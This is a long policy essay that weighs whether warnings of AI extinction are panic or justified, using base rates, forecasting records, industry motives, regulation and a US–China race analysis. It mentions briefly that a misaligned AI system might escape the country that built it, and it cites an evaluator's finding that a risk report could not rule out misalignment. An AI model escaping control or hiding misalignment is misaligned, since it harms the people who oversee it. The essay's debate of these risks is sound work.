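The theory explains how a fear spreads, but a justified fear could spread in the same way. Journalists and politicians would also have repeated Coxon's warning if it were correct. Calling the reaction a technopanic requires first showing that it goes beyond the evidence, which means investigating AI itself. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that the label does not make a technology harmless. Many of Thierer's cases also concern what new media might do to children's morals, which is a different kind of harm from an AI system breaking into a company's network.

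Thierer also warned that people will stop believing advocates who keep exaggerating, as happened to the boy who cried wolf. That is a good reason for anyone worried about AI to be careful with numbers like 10%, but a real danger can still follow false alarms, as the wolf does in the fable.

### What fifty false alarms would prove

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* mentions a common objection to forecasts of extinction, which is that human extinction has a base rate of zero. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. But a run of failures doesn't make success impossible, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to allow for this. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession estimates the chance that it happens next time as

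(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that before the first trial, every chance of success from 0% to 100% was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Suppose people have raised 50 alarms about the end of the world and all were false. The chance that the next one is true is then (0 + 1) / (50 + 2), or about 2%. This is well below Hubinger's 10%, so the record gives some reason to discount his estimate. But 2% is still too high to ignore when the prediction is that everyone will die.

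A skeptic can fairly object that the rule starts too high. With no record at all it gives 1/2, so the first person ever to announce the end of the world would have had an even chance of being right. If the skeptic starts instead at 1 in 1,000, by adding one imaginary true alarm and 999 imaginary false ones, fifty real false alarms lower the estimate only to 1 in 1,050. The skeptic's confidence then comes almost entirely from the starting point. So anyone who wants to get close to zero needs a reason to think AI is safe, beyond the failure of other predictions.

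### Which alarms belong on the list?

The answer also depends on how many past alarms we count. Laplace's rule gives the next alarm about an 8% chance of being true after 10 false ones, and about 0.2% after 500. Someone can therefore make the risk look much smaller by including the failed predictions of preachers and astrologers.

Coxon and Hubinger worked on the systems they fear, so they are not much like the owner of the Leeds hen. Very few people have warned that a technology they were building might kill everyone, and so few cases prove almost nothing either way. A skeptic can reply that every generation believes its own fears are the scientific ones. Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, was a Stanford biologist, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) relied on a computer model. This is a good reply, because failed predictions by respected scientists are a fair comparison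 for warnings about AI.

But some of the other entries are doubtful. Lewis says that the earlier panics all proved wrong, then makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks posed a real existential threat. No such war has happened, so that alarm was false too if the only test is whether the disaster arrived. But a risk can be real even if the disaster never happens. Hubinger's estimate likewise leaves a nearly 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone within a decade, so survival until 2036 would be only weak evidence that he was wrong.

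Other warnings were partly right. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization, but bombers later destroyed much of Dresden and Tokyo. A 2019 forecast said the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and Lewis also counts it as a failure because Covid killed 7 million. Governments officially reported about that many deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was not far off.

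Climate deadlines are a mixed case. In 2018 Thunberg repeated a claim that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The claim was badly exaggerated, but the five years were a deadline for action rather than, as Hyden suggests, a date for the apocalypse. Activists do lose credibility when deadlines like this pass and their demands stay the same, which is the main complaint in The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*.

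Predictions of total ruin have therefore been much less accurate than predictions of great harm. This supports Lowry's argument against Hubinger, but not against people who fear a lesser disaster.

### An extinction would leave no record

If an alarm about human extinction had proved true, no historian would be left to add it to the list. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about observers, not to the company.) The paper discusses asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but its argument applies to any disaster that leaves no witnesses.

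Imagine 1,000 worlds that each go through 50 alarms. If every alarm has a 2% chance of being true and fatal, about 364 worlds survive. If the chance is 10%, only about 5 do. In both cases, the survivors look back on 50 alarms and no extinction, because no one survives a fatal alarm.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this gap biases the record. A skeptic can use the same imaginary worlds to explain why survival still counts as evidence. People were about 70 times more likely to survive at a 2% risk than at a 10% risk, so being alive gives them a good reason to believe the lower figure. This seems right, but it gives the skeptic strong evidence only against a high risk per alarm. Survival is weak evidence against a small one, because all 1,000 worlds would have survived at zero risk, which is less than three times as many as at 2%.

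### Warnings that people acted on

People may have prevented some predicted disasters by listening to the warnings. Y2K is the most disputed example. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion worldwide on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on New Year's Day.

The Y2K fault was real, and a poorly fixed computer in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. But John Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist, argued in *The Y2K Scare* that countries and small businesses that did little to prepare came through about as well as those that spent heavily. This is the nearest thing to a control group, and it suggests that much of the money was wasted. The comparison isn't perfect, because the countries that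 did little could use software that American companies had already repaired, and some had fewer old systems. Repairs probably prevented many nuisances and some serious failures, but there is little evidence that they prevented the collapse some people had feared.

The ozone treaty is a much better example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning dramatically every spring. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. President Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. Atmospheric levels of CFCs have since fallen, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer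 if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without limits on CFCs and found that two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. That figure comes from a model, but scientists have measured both the damage and the recovery.

Landau-Taylor lists replacing CFCs among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" solved. But in the same passage he says that most wealthy countries made pollution controls compulsory in the 1970s, so governments often had to require the remedies that industry invented.

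Skeptics have two replies. First, the ozone problem was unusually easy to handle. Scientists could measure the hole, they knew which gases caused it, and manufacturers could switch to substitutes. Nobody can measure the danger from superintelligence in that way. Second, if every failed prediction counts as a warning that people heeded, no prediction can ever be proved wrong. Farmers avoided the famines Ehrlich predicted largely by planting new kinds of wheat and rice, which plant breeders had been working on long before he published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. More technology solved that problem, as people who want to carry on with AI would expect. Credit for preventing a disaster should go only to warnings that demonstrably changed what happened, as the ozone warning did.

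### The comparison with Covid

The title of Michael Lind's essay *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) compares the fear of AI to the fear of Covid. Covid is a strange example of a false alarm, because it killed millions of people. The comparison makes more sense as an argument about the response. Emergency measures can do more harm than the emergency and outlast it, and this could be true of AI rules even if the danger from AI is real. The essay includes the line "Rushed regulation is bad regulation." Lind thinks existing laws can deal with AI if legislators modify them where necessary, because AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense.

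David Moschella had drawn a similar lesson three years earlier in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. He thought Covid showed the danger of making major decisions quickly and under pressure. Gary Bauer made a partisan version of the argument in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026). He agreed that Covid was a serious disease but accused Democratic governors of using it as an excuse to shut down the economy, and he suspected a similar motive behind the AI panic before the midterms. But Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis in Florida and Mike DeWine in Ohio, also ordered people to stay at home in 2020.

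Roger Bate offers a better explanation of why emergency measures last too long in Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. When governments act to prevent a catastrophe, he writes, "feedback weakens." Officials can say that their measures worked if the catastrophe doesn't come, or that the measures should have been stricter if it does, so neither outcome gives them a reason to stop. For example, American airport security made most passengers take off their shoes from 2006 to 2025 because a man had tried and failed to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb in 2001.

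Covid gives evidence for both sides. Many American schools stayed closed for much too long, and children fell behind. But the vaccines arrived so soon partly because the first Trump administration took a rushed and expensive gamble and paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Waiting also does more harm when a problem grows exponentially. If infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many. If task lengths kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR measured, a law that took 18 months to take effect would apply to models that could handle tasks 32 times as long.

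The comparison is a good argument against giving officials open-ended emergency powers, though Frazier's expiring rules would address much of that concern. It is less persuasive against letting outside evaluators into AI companies, which would disrupt ordinary life far less than closing a school.

### How forecasts about AI have done

AI forecasters' record does not look much like Harold Camping's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, including the superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events. The main exception was company leaders, who were too optimistic, but only slightly.

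Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, and he still guessed too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd thinks AI solved one of those in September 2026.

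Other comparisons are less dramatic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low. Some of the most alarmed forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

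Skeptics have made forecasts too. In 2023 Moschella wrote that general machine intelligence surpassing humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever," and that there would be plenty of time to decide what to do. The first prediction could still prove right, but that is much less likely now than it was then.

Predictions of harm have been less accurate than predictions of ability. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei helped build GPT-2 at OpenAI, so skeptics have some reason to remember it when he warns of harm now. But OpenAI had presented its decision as a precaution and had not predicted a catastrophe. People have since used much better models for scams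 and fake articles, so the company was probably right about the kinds of harm and wrong about how soon they would matter.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is mixed in the same way. In 2021, before he worked on "AI 2027," he wrote a detailed story about the next five years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) says Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents that could carry out tasks. But the surge of AI propaganda he expected was milder than he feared, the internet did not divide into ideological camps as he predicted, and he says he was "probably just wrong" that AI would change people's political views. Nardo thinks forecasters can predict technical progress by extending a trend, but have no such method for politics and culture. The harm AI does depends partly on how people respond to it, so it may be hard to predict for the same reason.

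The best test of whether good forecasters have better judgment about extinction is a tournament that began in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for experts in the field. But across all 38 questions, the more accurate participants were about as worried about existential risk as the others. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI will soon stop improving, but they don't show that Hubinger is right about what it will do. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, at the end of the decade that worried Coxon.

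## Do AI companies profit from alarm?

Forecasters' past scores don't help much in judging the risk of extinction, so many people judged the September warnings by what the people giving them stood to gain. Conservative critics thought AI companies could profit from fear in three ways. Alarm could advertise the product, because anything that could end the world must be very powerful. It could persuade governments to pass rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. It could also give the leading companies an excuse to form a cartel or ask for a bailout.

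### The charge

The Daily Wire, a conservative media company, concluded that Anthropic's warnings that its product might kill people were "an op." Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and the article said the warnings seemed as foolish as Taco Bell launching a burrito by describing what it would do to people's intestines. It argued that the warnings made Claude look powerful just after OpenAI had claimed the lead with GPT-6 Astra, and that they might bring regulation that eliminated Anthropic's competitors.

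As evidence, the article noted that Coxon had spent at most five months at Anthropic and that *The Wall Street Journal* had his story before he posted it. The first three advocates to share the post worked for groups that had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, or for affiliates of such groups.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. People who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and groups that campaign about AI risk would quickly share a warning about it whoever funded them. Tallinn also helped found a center for the study of existential risk at Cambridge University in 2012, nine years before Anthropic existed, so his investment in the company cannot be the source of his worry. The Daily Wire itself thought the concerns should be taken seriously, even if the people raising them had bad motives.

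The columnist Ann Coulter (2026) argued in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* that complying with regulation has a fixed cost, which a large company barely notices but a newcomer may not survive. Suppose an annual safety audit cost $20 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so it would take in that much in under three hours. A startup with sales of $10 million a year would need two years.

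David Strom (2026), in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, thought the companies' real target was open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run. Two days later, in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), he added that the leading companies faced a "financial apocalypse" and wanted to become "too big to fail." In the same column, though, he called a hostile country with a good model "reason enough to be very worried."

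David Sacks told Altman and Amodei in a post to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted him with approval and advised the country's tech elites to "shut up and code."

Sacks also wrote that after the Hugging Face incident it was "simply good business" for the companies to give up some power in exchange for reliability, since customers want models that behave predictably. If this were the only consideration, each company would slow down on its own and a cartel would be pointless. An agreement is useful only if a company that slows down alone would lose out to competitors that don't, which was Amodei's reason for wanting an agreement.

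### Stigler, and the bootleggers and Baptists

The theory behind Coulter's argument comes from George Stigler, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the University of Chicago. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he argued that industries usually want regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule takes $1 a year from each of 100 million customers and splits the money evenly among five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers will bother to fight it over $1. An industry can use the state to get subsidies, keep prices up, hamper substitutes or keep out new competitors.

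Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added the moralists in 1983. Some American states banned Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to contribute. The two groups did not have to meet. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers.

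Yandle's version fits the events of September better than the idea that the resignation was staged, because Coxon could have been sincere and still useful to Anthropic. But it leaves open whether the alarm about AI is justified.

Coulter's examples have the same gap. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly where and how much they could charge. It never approved a new major carrier in that time, according to Erick Erickson's Patriot Post column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Coulter notes that flying became cheaper and safer after deregulation. But Congress kept the safety rules when it removed the controls on fares and routes, and the Federal Aviation Administration still has to certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. The example is a good argument against letting a regulator control competition, but it gives little reason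 to oppose testing a machine before people rely on it.

She also cites Philip Morris, which lobbied for a 2009 law that restricted cigarette marketing. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because Philip Morris, which had the best-known brand, had the least need to advertise. Their suspicion about the company's motive was reasonable, but it had no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer, which they do.

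### Which rules the companies wanted

Most of the leading companies opposed regulation when legislators proposed it. If they were using alarm to win regulation, we would expect them to have supported it.

| Measure | What it would do | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Require safety plans and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
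| California's SB 53 (2025) | Require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic | Meta, OpenAI |
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic |

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, criticizes Anthropic for opposing SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and then endorsing a far weaker law, which he signed. The criticism fairly describes Anthropic's position on the original SB 1047, but after legislators narrowed the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

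SB 53 suited Anthropic because the company already published the kind of safety plan that the law requires. But the law does little to keep out newcomers, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. Coulter's struggling startup would not face them.

Anthropic has also written its own bill. Lansing cites an October Politico report that the company's representatives were quietly promoting a proposal to let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people." Stigler's argument about regulation is relevant to a company that drafts its own. But a power to block the most dangerous models would fall first on the companies that build the most powerful ones, including Anthropic.

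OpenAI's record looks more opportunistic. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. By 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". This reversal is a good reason to distrust what he says about regulation, but it fits poorly with the charge that he raised alarm to win such a rule, since he later opposed it.

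The AI industry's early money in the 2026 midterm campaign mostly opposed regulation too. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It wants a light federal framework instead of state laws. The following February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, and it may well be trying to buy the rules it prefers. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on AI and many other subjects, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $3 million each.

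Sacks made a more specific complaint about the outside evaluators, calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," according to The Patriot Post. Conflicts like this can do real damage. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that soon failed. METR has been less lenient. In its October review, it found Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Still, the evaluators would be easier to trust if someone other than the companies chose them.

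### The cartel and the bailout

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini took the cartel charge to a federal court in California. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company) on behalf of paying users nationwide. Their main claim, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), is that the companies agreed on September 12, the day of Amodei's essay, to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a subscription worth less.

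The complaint dates the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They would also let the companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

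Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" to cover safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, despite the engineers' argument that cheap work would endanger the public. The companies' best defense is probably that an essay and some approving replies on social media are not an agreement.

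The lawsuit gives little support to the view that the danger is imaginary. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

A joint slowdown could save the companies a lot of money, because each could sell its current models for longer before paying to train the next. But customers could leave for a company that had not agreed to slow down. The Patriot Post's column estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders paused for four months and Meta did not, they would lose their lead. To profit, a cartel of leading companies would therefore need rules that also slowed the companies behind it, and Amodei's critics are right to watch for such rules.

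There is much less evidence for the bailout. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips, then took the remark back. Sacks answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar was talking about the price of chips and did not cite the danger of AI as a reason for government support.

Anthropic is in little immediate danger of running out of money. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it can pay only if it keeps growing very fast. A slowdown would make that harder, so fear of bankruptcy would be a poor reason to ask for one.

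### What Anthropic told investors, and what it did

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, came out on October 26. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company had raised this concern. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts that section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

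The length of the filing's risk section and its mention of extinction don't reveal much about what Anthropic believes, even though the law against lying to investors might make the filing seem better evidence than a television interview. Shareholders can sue a company for hiding a risk, but they have little to sue over if it lists a risk that never materializes, so lawyers tend to include everything they can think of.

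The offering's tone is more useful evidence. Mowshowitz, who is worried about extinction himself, thought Anthropic had mentioned extinction only briefly and had played down the danger "quite a lot." If alarm attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to use it in a share offering. A cynic could reply that the company gains from alarming legislators, who may then pass rules, but still has to reassure investors, who won't buy shares if they are frightened.

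A reputation for caution probably helps Anthropic win customers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety "central to its brand," and a bank choosing an AI supplier may prefer the careful one. That gives Anthropic a reason to praise its safety work, but much less reason to let its head of alignment science announce that the company has no plan for controlling a superintelligence. The same analyst sees rogue models as a risk to the investment because they could lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation and lost trust.

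Anthropic told investors that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors," a passage Lansing quotes. It also warned that its views might provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It had already faced such a backlash. In February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, according to Nolan. The dispute suggests that Anthropic will give up some business for a principle, although this principle had nothing to do with extinction.

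Critics can also find support in the filing. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei wants everyone to slow this same process down. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not limit the pace of its research unless the rest of the industry did.

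Five weeks later, Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027," estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals do not have to wait.

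An action is good evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would find it too expensive. The delay gains the world only two or three days, but Anthropic has put off its next model by six weeks in a race it says it must not lose. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue this will cost. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid a security failure just as it sells shares. So the delay is modest evidence that Amodei means what he says, and it suggests that one company can achieve very little by waiting alone.

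### The money in calm

People who say there is nothing to fear may also have money at stake. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, mostly from chips for data centers. A slowdown that cut its sales by a tenth would cost it more than $20 billion a year, so Jensen Huang's estimate of zero deserves at least as much suspicion as Amodei's alarm. Nvidia has also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, whose warnings Huang dismisses.

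Investors have similar interests. Andreessen's firm owns shares in many AI startups that might have to pay to comply with regulation. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks, who was then making AI policy at the White House, had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. He disputed the report. These interests don't make either man wrong about regulation, but a critic who dismisses Amodei because he owns shares in an AI company should dismiss Andreessen and Sacks for the same reason.

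Some people who warn about AI have no company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them.

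The Spectator's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) suggests that such people are also motivated by status. Scaremongering can turn an academic or a former executive into a public intellectual, and more regulation means more jobs for experts. That is sometimes true, but a columnist can also gain status by mocking experts. If wanting an audience counts as a conflict of interest, everybody in the dispute has one, so it doesn't help in deciding whom to believe.

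### Sincere and mistaken

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the insiders believe what they say and are wrong. He says practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking. Its members' careers, fortunes and love affairs are all tied to the same circle, he writes, and they have talked one another into extreme beliefs. In his view, the free publicity for AI is only a byproduct. He expected Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

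"Practically everyone" is too strong. Hinton, for one, reached his views after decades in academic research. A closed circle might explain why people share a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. It also doesn't support carrying on, because Karpf himself wants to slow the industry down by fighting the construction of data centers.

But Karpf is right that the number of people who share a fear can overstate the evidence for it. If most of the nearly 1,400 AI company employees who supported a slowdown learned their fears from the same few essays and colleagues, their agreement is much closer to one independent opinion than to 1,400.

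### What motive can prove

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work out how much a suspect motive should matter. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that AI is seriously dangerous, and then an AI company issues a warning. The company would warn people with probability 0.9 if the danger was real. Because alarm is good for business, it would also do so with probability 0.6 if the danger was not real. The belief should then rise to

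(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14, or about 14%.

In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn of it in 90 of those. It would also give false warnings in 540 of the other 900 cases, so only 90 of its 630 warnings would be true.

Now suppose the warning comes from a disinterested scientist, who would also warn of a real danger with probability 0.9 but would raise a false alarm with probability only 0.1. There would be 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, so the belief should rise to 50%, even if the scientist used exactly the same words as the first speaker.

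If a company were equally likely to give a warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning would leave the estimated probability of danger at 10%, where it started. To lower that estimate, a critic needs evidence about AI itself, or a reason to think that companies are more likely to give warnings when there is no danger. Coulter and Strom offer reasons to ignore Amodei's testimony, but those reasons are not evidence that AI is safe.

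The same rule applies to reassurance. Suppose a chipmaker would have an 80% chance of calling AI safe if it was safe and a 60% chance if it was dangerous, because it sells chips either way. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that AI was dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 8% after hearing the chipmaker call it safe.

Karpf's point about the closed circle can matter more than any one speaker's motive. Using the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, ten company insiders who each judged the evidence independently would raise the belief from 10% to about 87%. If nine of them were repeating the first, the belief would rise only to 14%, the same as with one insider. The real insiders are somewhere between these two cases, and nobody has a good way to measure where.

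Erickson reveals at the end of his column that Claude, Anthropic's own product, wrote nearly all of this case against Anthropic, with a few edits from him. It is hard to say how much to discount a source like that, but easier to check its claims. The column is wrong that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, led Anthropic's first big round of investment; Tallinn did. Its argument that audits burden a startup more than a large company is sound, regardless of who wrote it.

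## Would American restraint hand the lead to China?

Someone can believe that AI is dangerous, trust Amodei's motives and still oppose a slowdown because of China. The argument is that China would sign a deal to limit AI and then cheat, because the United States could not check whether China was complying. American companies would slow down while Chinese companies kept going, and Americans would end up facing superior AI in hostile hands. Lowry and Speaker Johnson argued along these lines in September. So did Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, which endorsed Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins.

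That view assumes the race has an end. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, common among American policymakers, that the first country to build something like human-level AI will win because it can use its advantage strategically. If the advantage is too small or brief for that, falling behind would be more like losing the lead in solar panels, which hurt American industry but did not endanger the country.

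### The nuclear freeze

On December 1, Noah Rothman criticized AI protesters for taking the nuclear freeze movement as their model and called them the technology's "most dogmatic opponents." He also quoted the conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity."

The nuclear freeze movement began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recommends the campaign to opponents of AI partly because her plan was simple and would have bound both sides. Voters in western Massachusetts districts that Reagan carried approved a freeze proposition in 1980 with 59% of the vote, and in June 1982 about a million people marched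 to Central Park in New York. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the freeze never became policy.

Opponents of a nuclear freeze had a serious strategic objection. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of new SS-20 missiles, most within range of Western Europe, where NATO had nothing comparable yet. A freeze would have made that advantage permanent and left Moscow with little reason to negotiate it away.

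Events partly supported them. NATO began deploying its own missiles in 1983, and four years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the whole class and led the two countries to destroy 2,692 missiles. But Reagan got this result by negotiating with a government he distrusted and insisting on inspections. American inspectors visited Soviet bases, and a team stayed at a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years to check what left it. Later treaties limited long-range weapons too, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

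Lowry also has some good examples from arms control. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 and left it five years later. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons program for almost two decades. The Soviet government kept one agreement and broke the other, which suggests that inspection matters more than trust.

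As with nuclear weapons, the biggest AI projects need large, conspicuous installations, and each side expects the other to cheat. Most of the differences make AI harder to control. Inspectors can count missiles, but a model is a file that anyone can copy, and the data center that trained it may also serve hospitals and banks. The first big treaty came seven years after Forsberg's proposal, which is a long time in AI. The two superpowers also had roughly equal arsenals overall, whereas a freeze on AI today would keep China in second place.

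Restraint is easier with AI than with missiles in one respect. A misaligned AI system might escape from the country that built it, which a missile does not do, so each country has a selfish reason to be cautious with its own AI.

### Two versions of the race

Game theory can show how much that selfish reason matters. Suppose the United States and China each choose to slow down or to race. The first number in each cell of the tables below is how good the result is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

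In the first version, winning the race is the best thing that can happen to a country:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China slows, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which goodwill does not solve.

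In the second version, a country that wins a reckless race may lose control of what it has built, so winning is worth only 2:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

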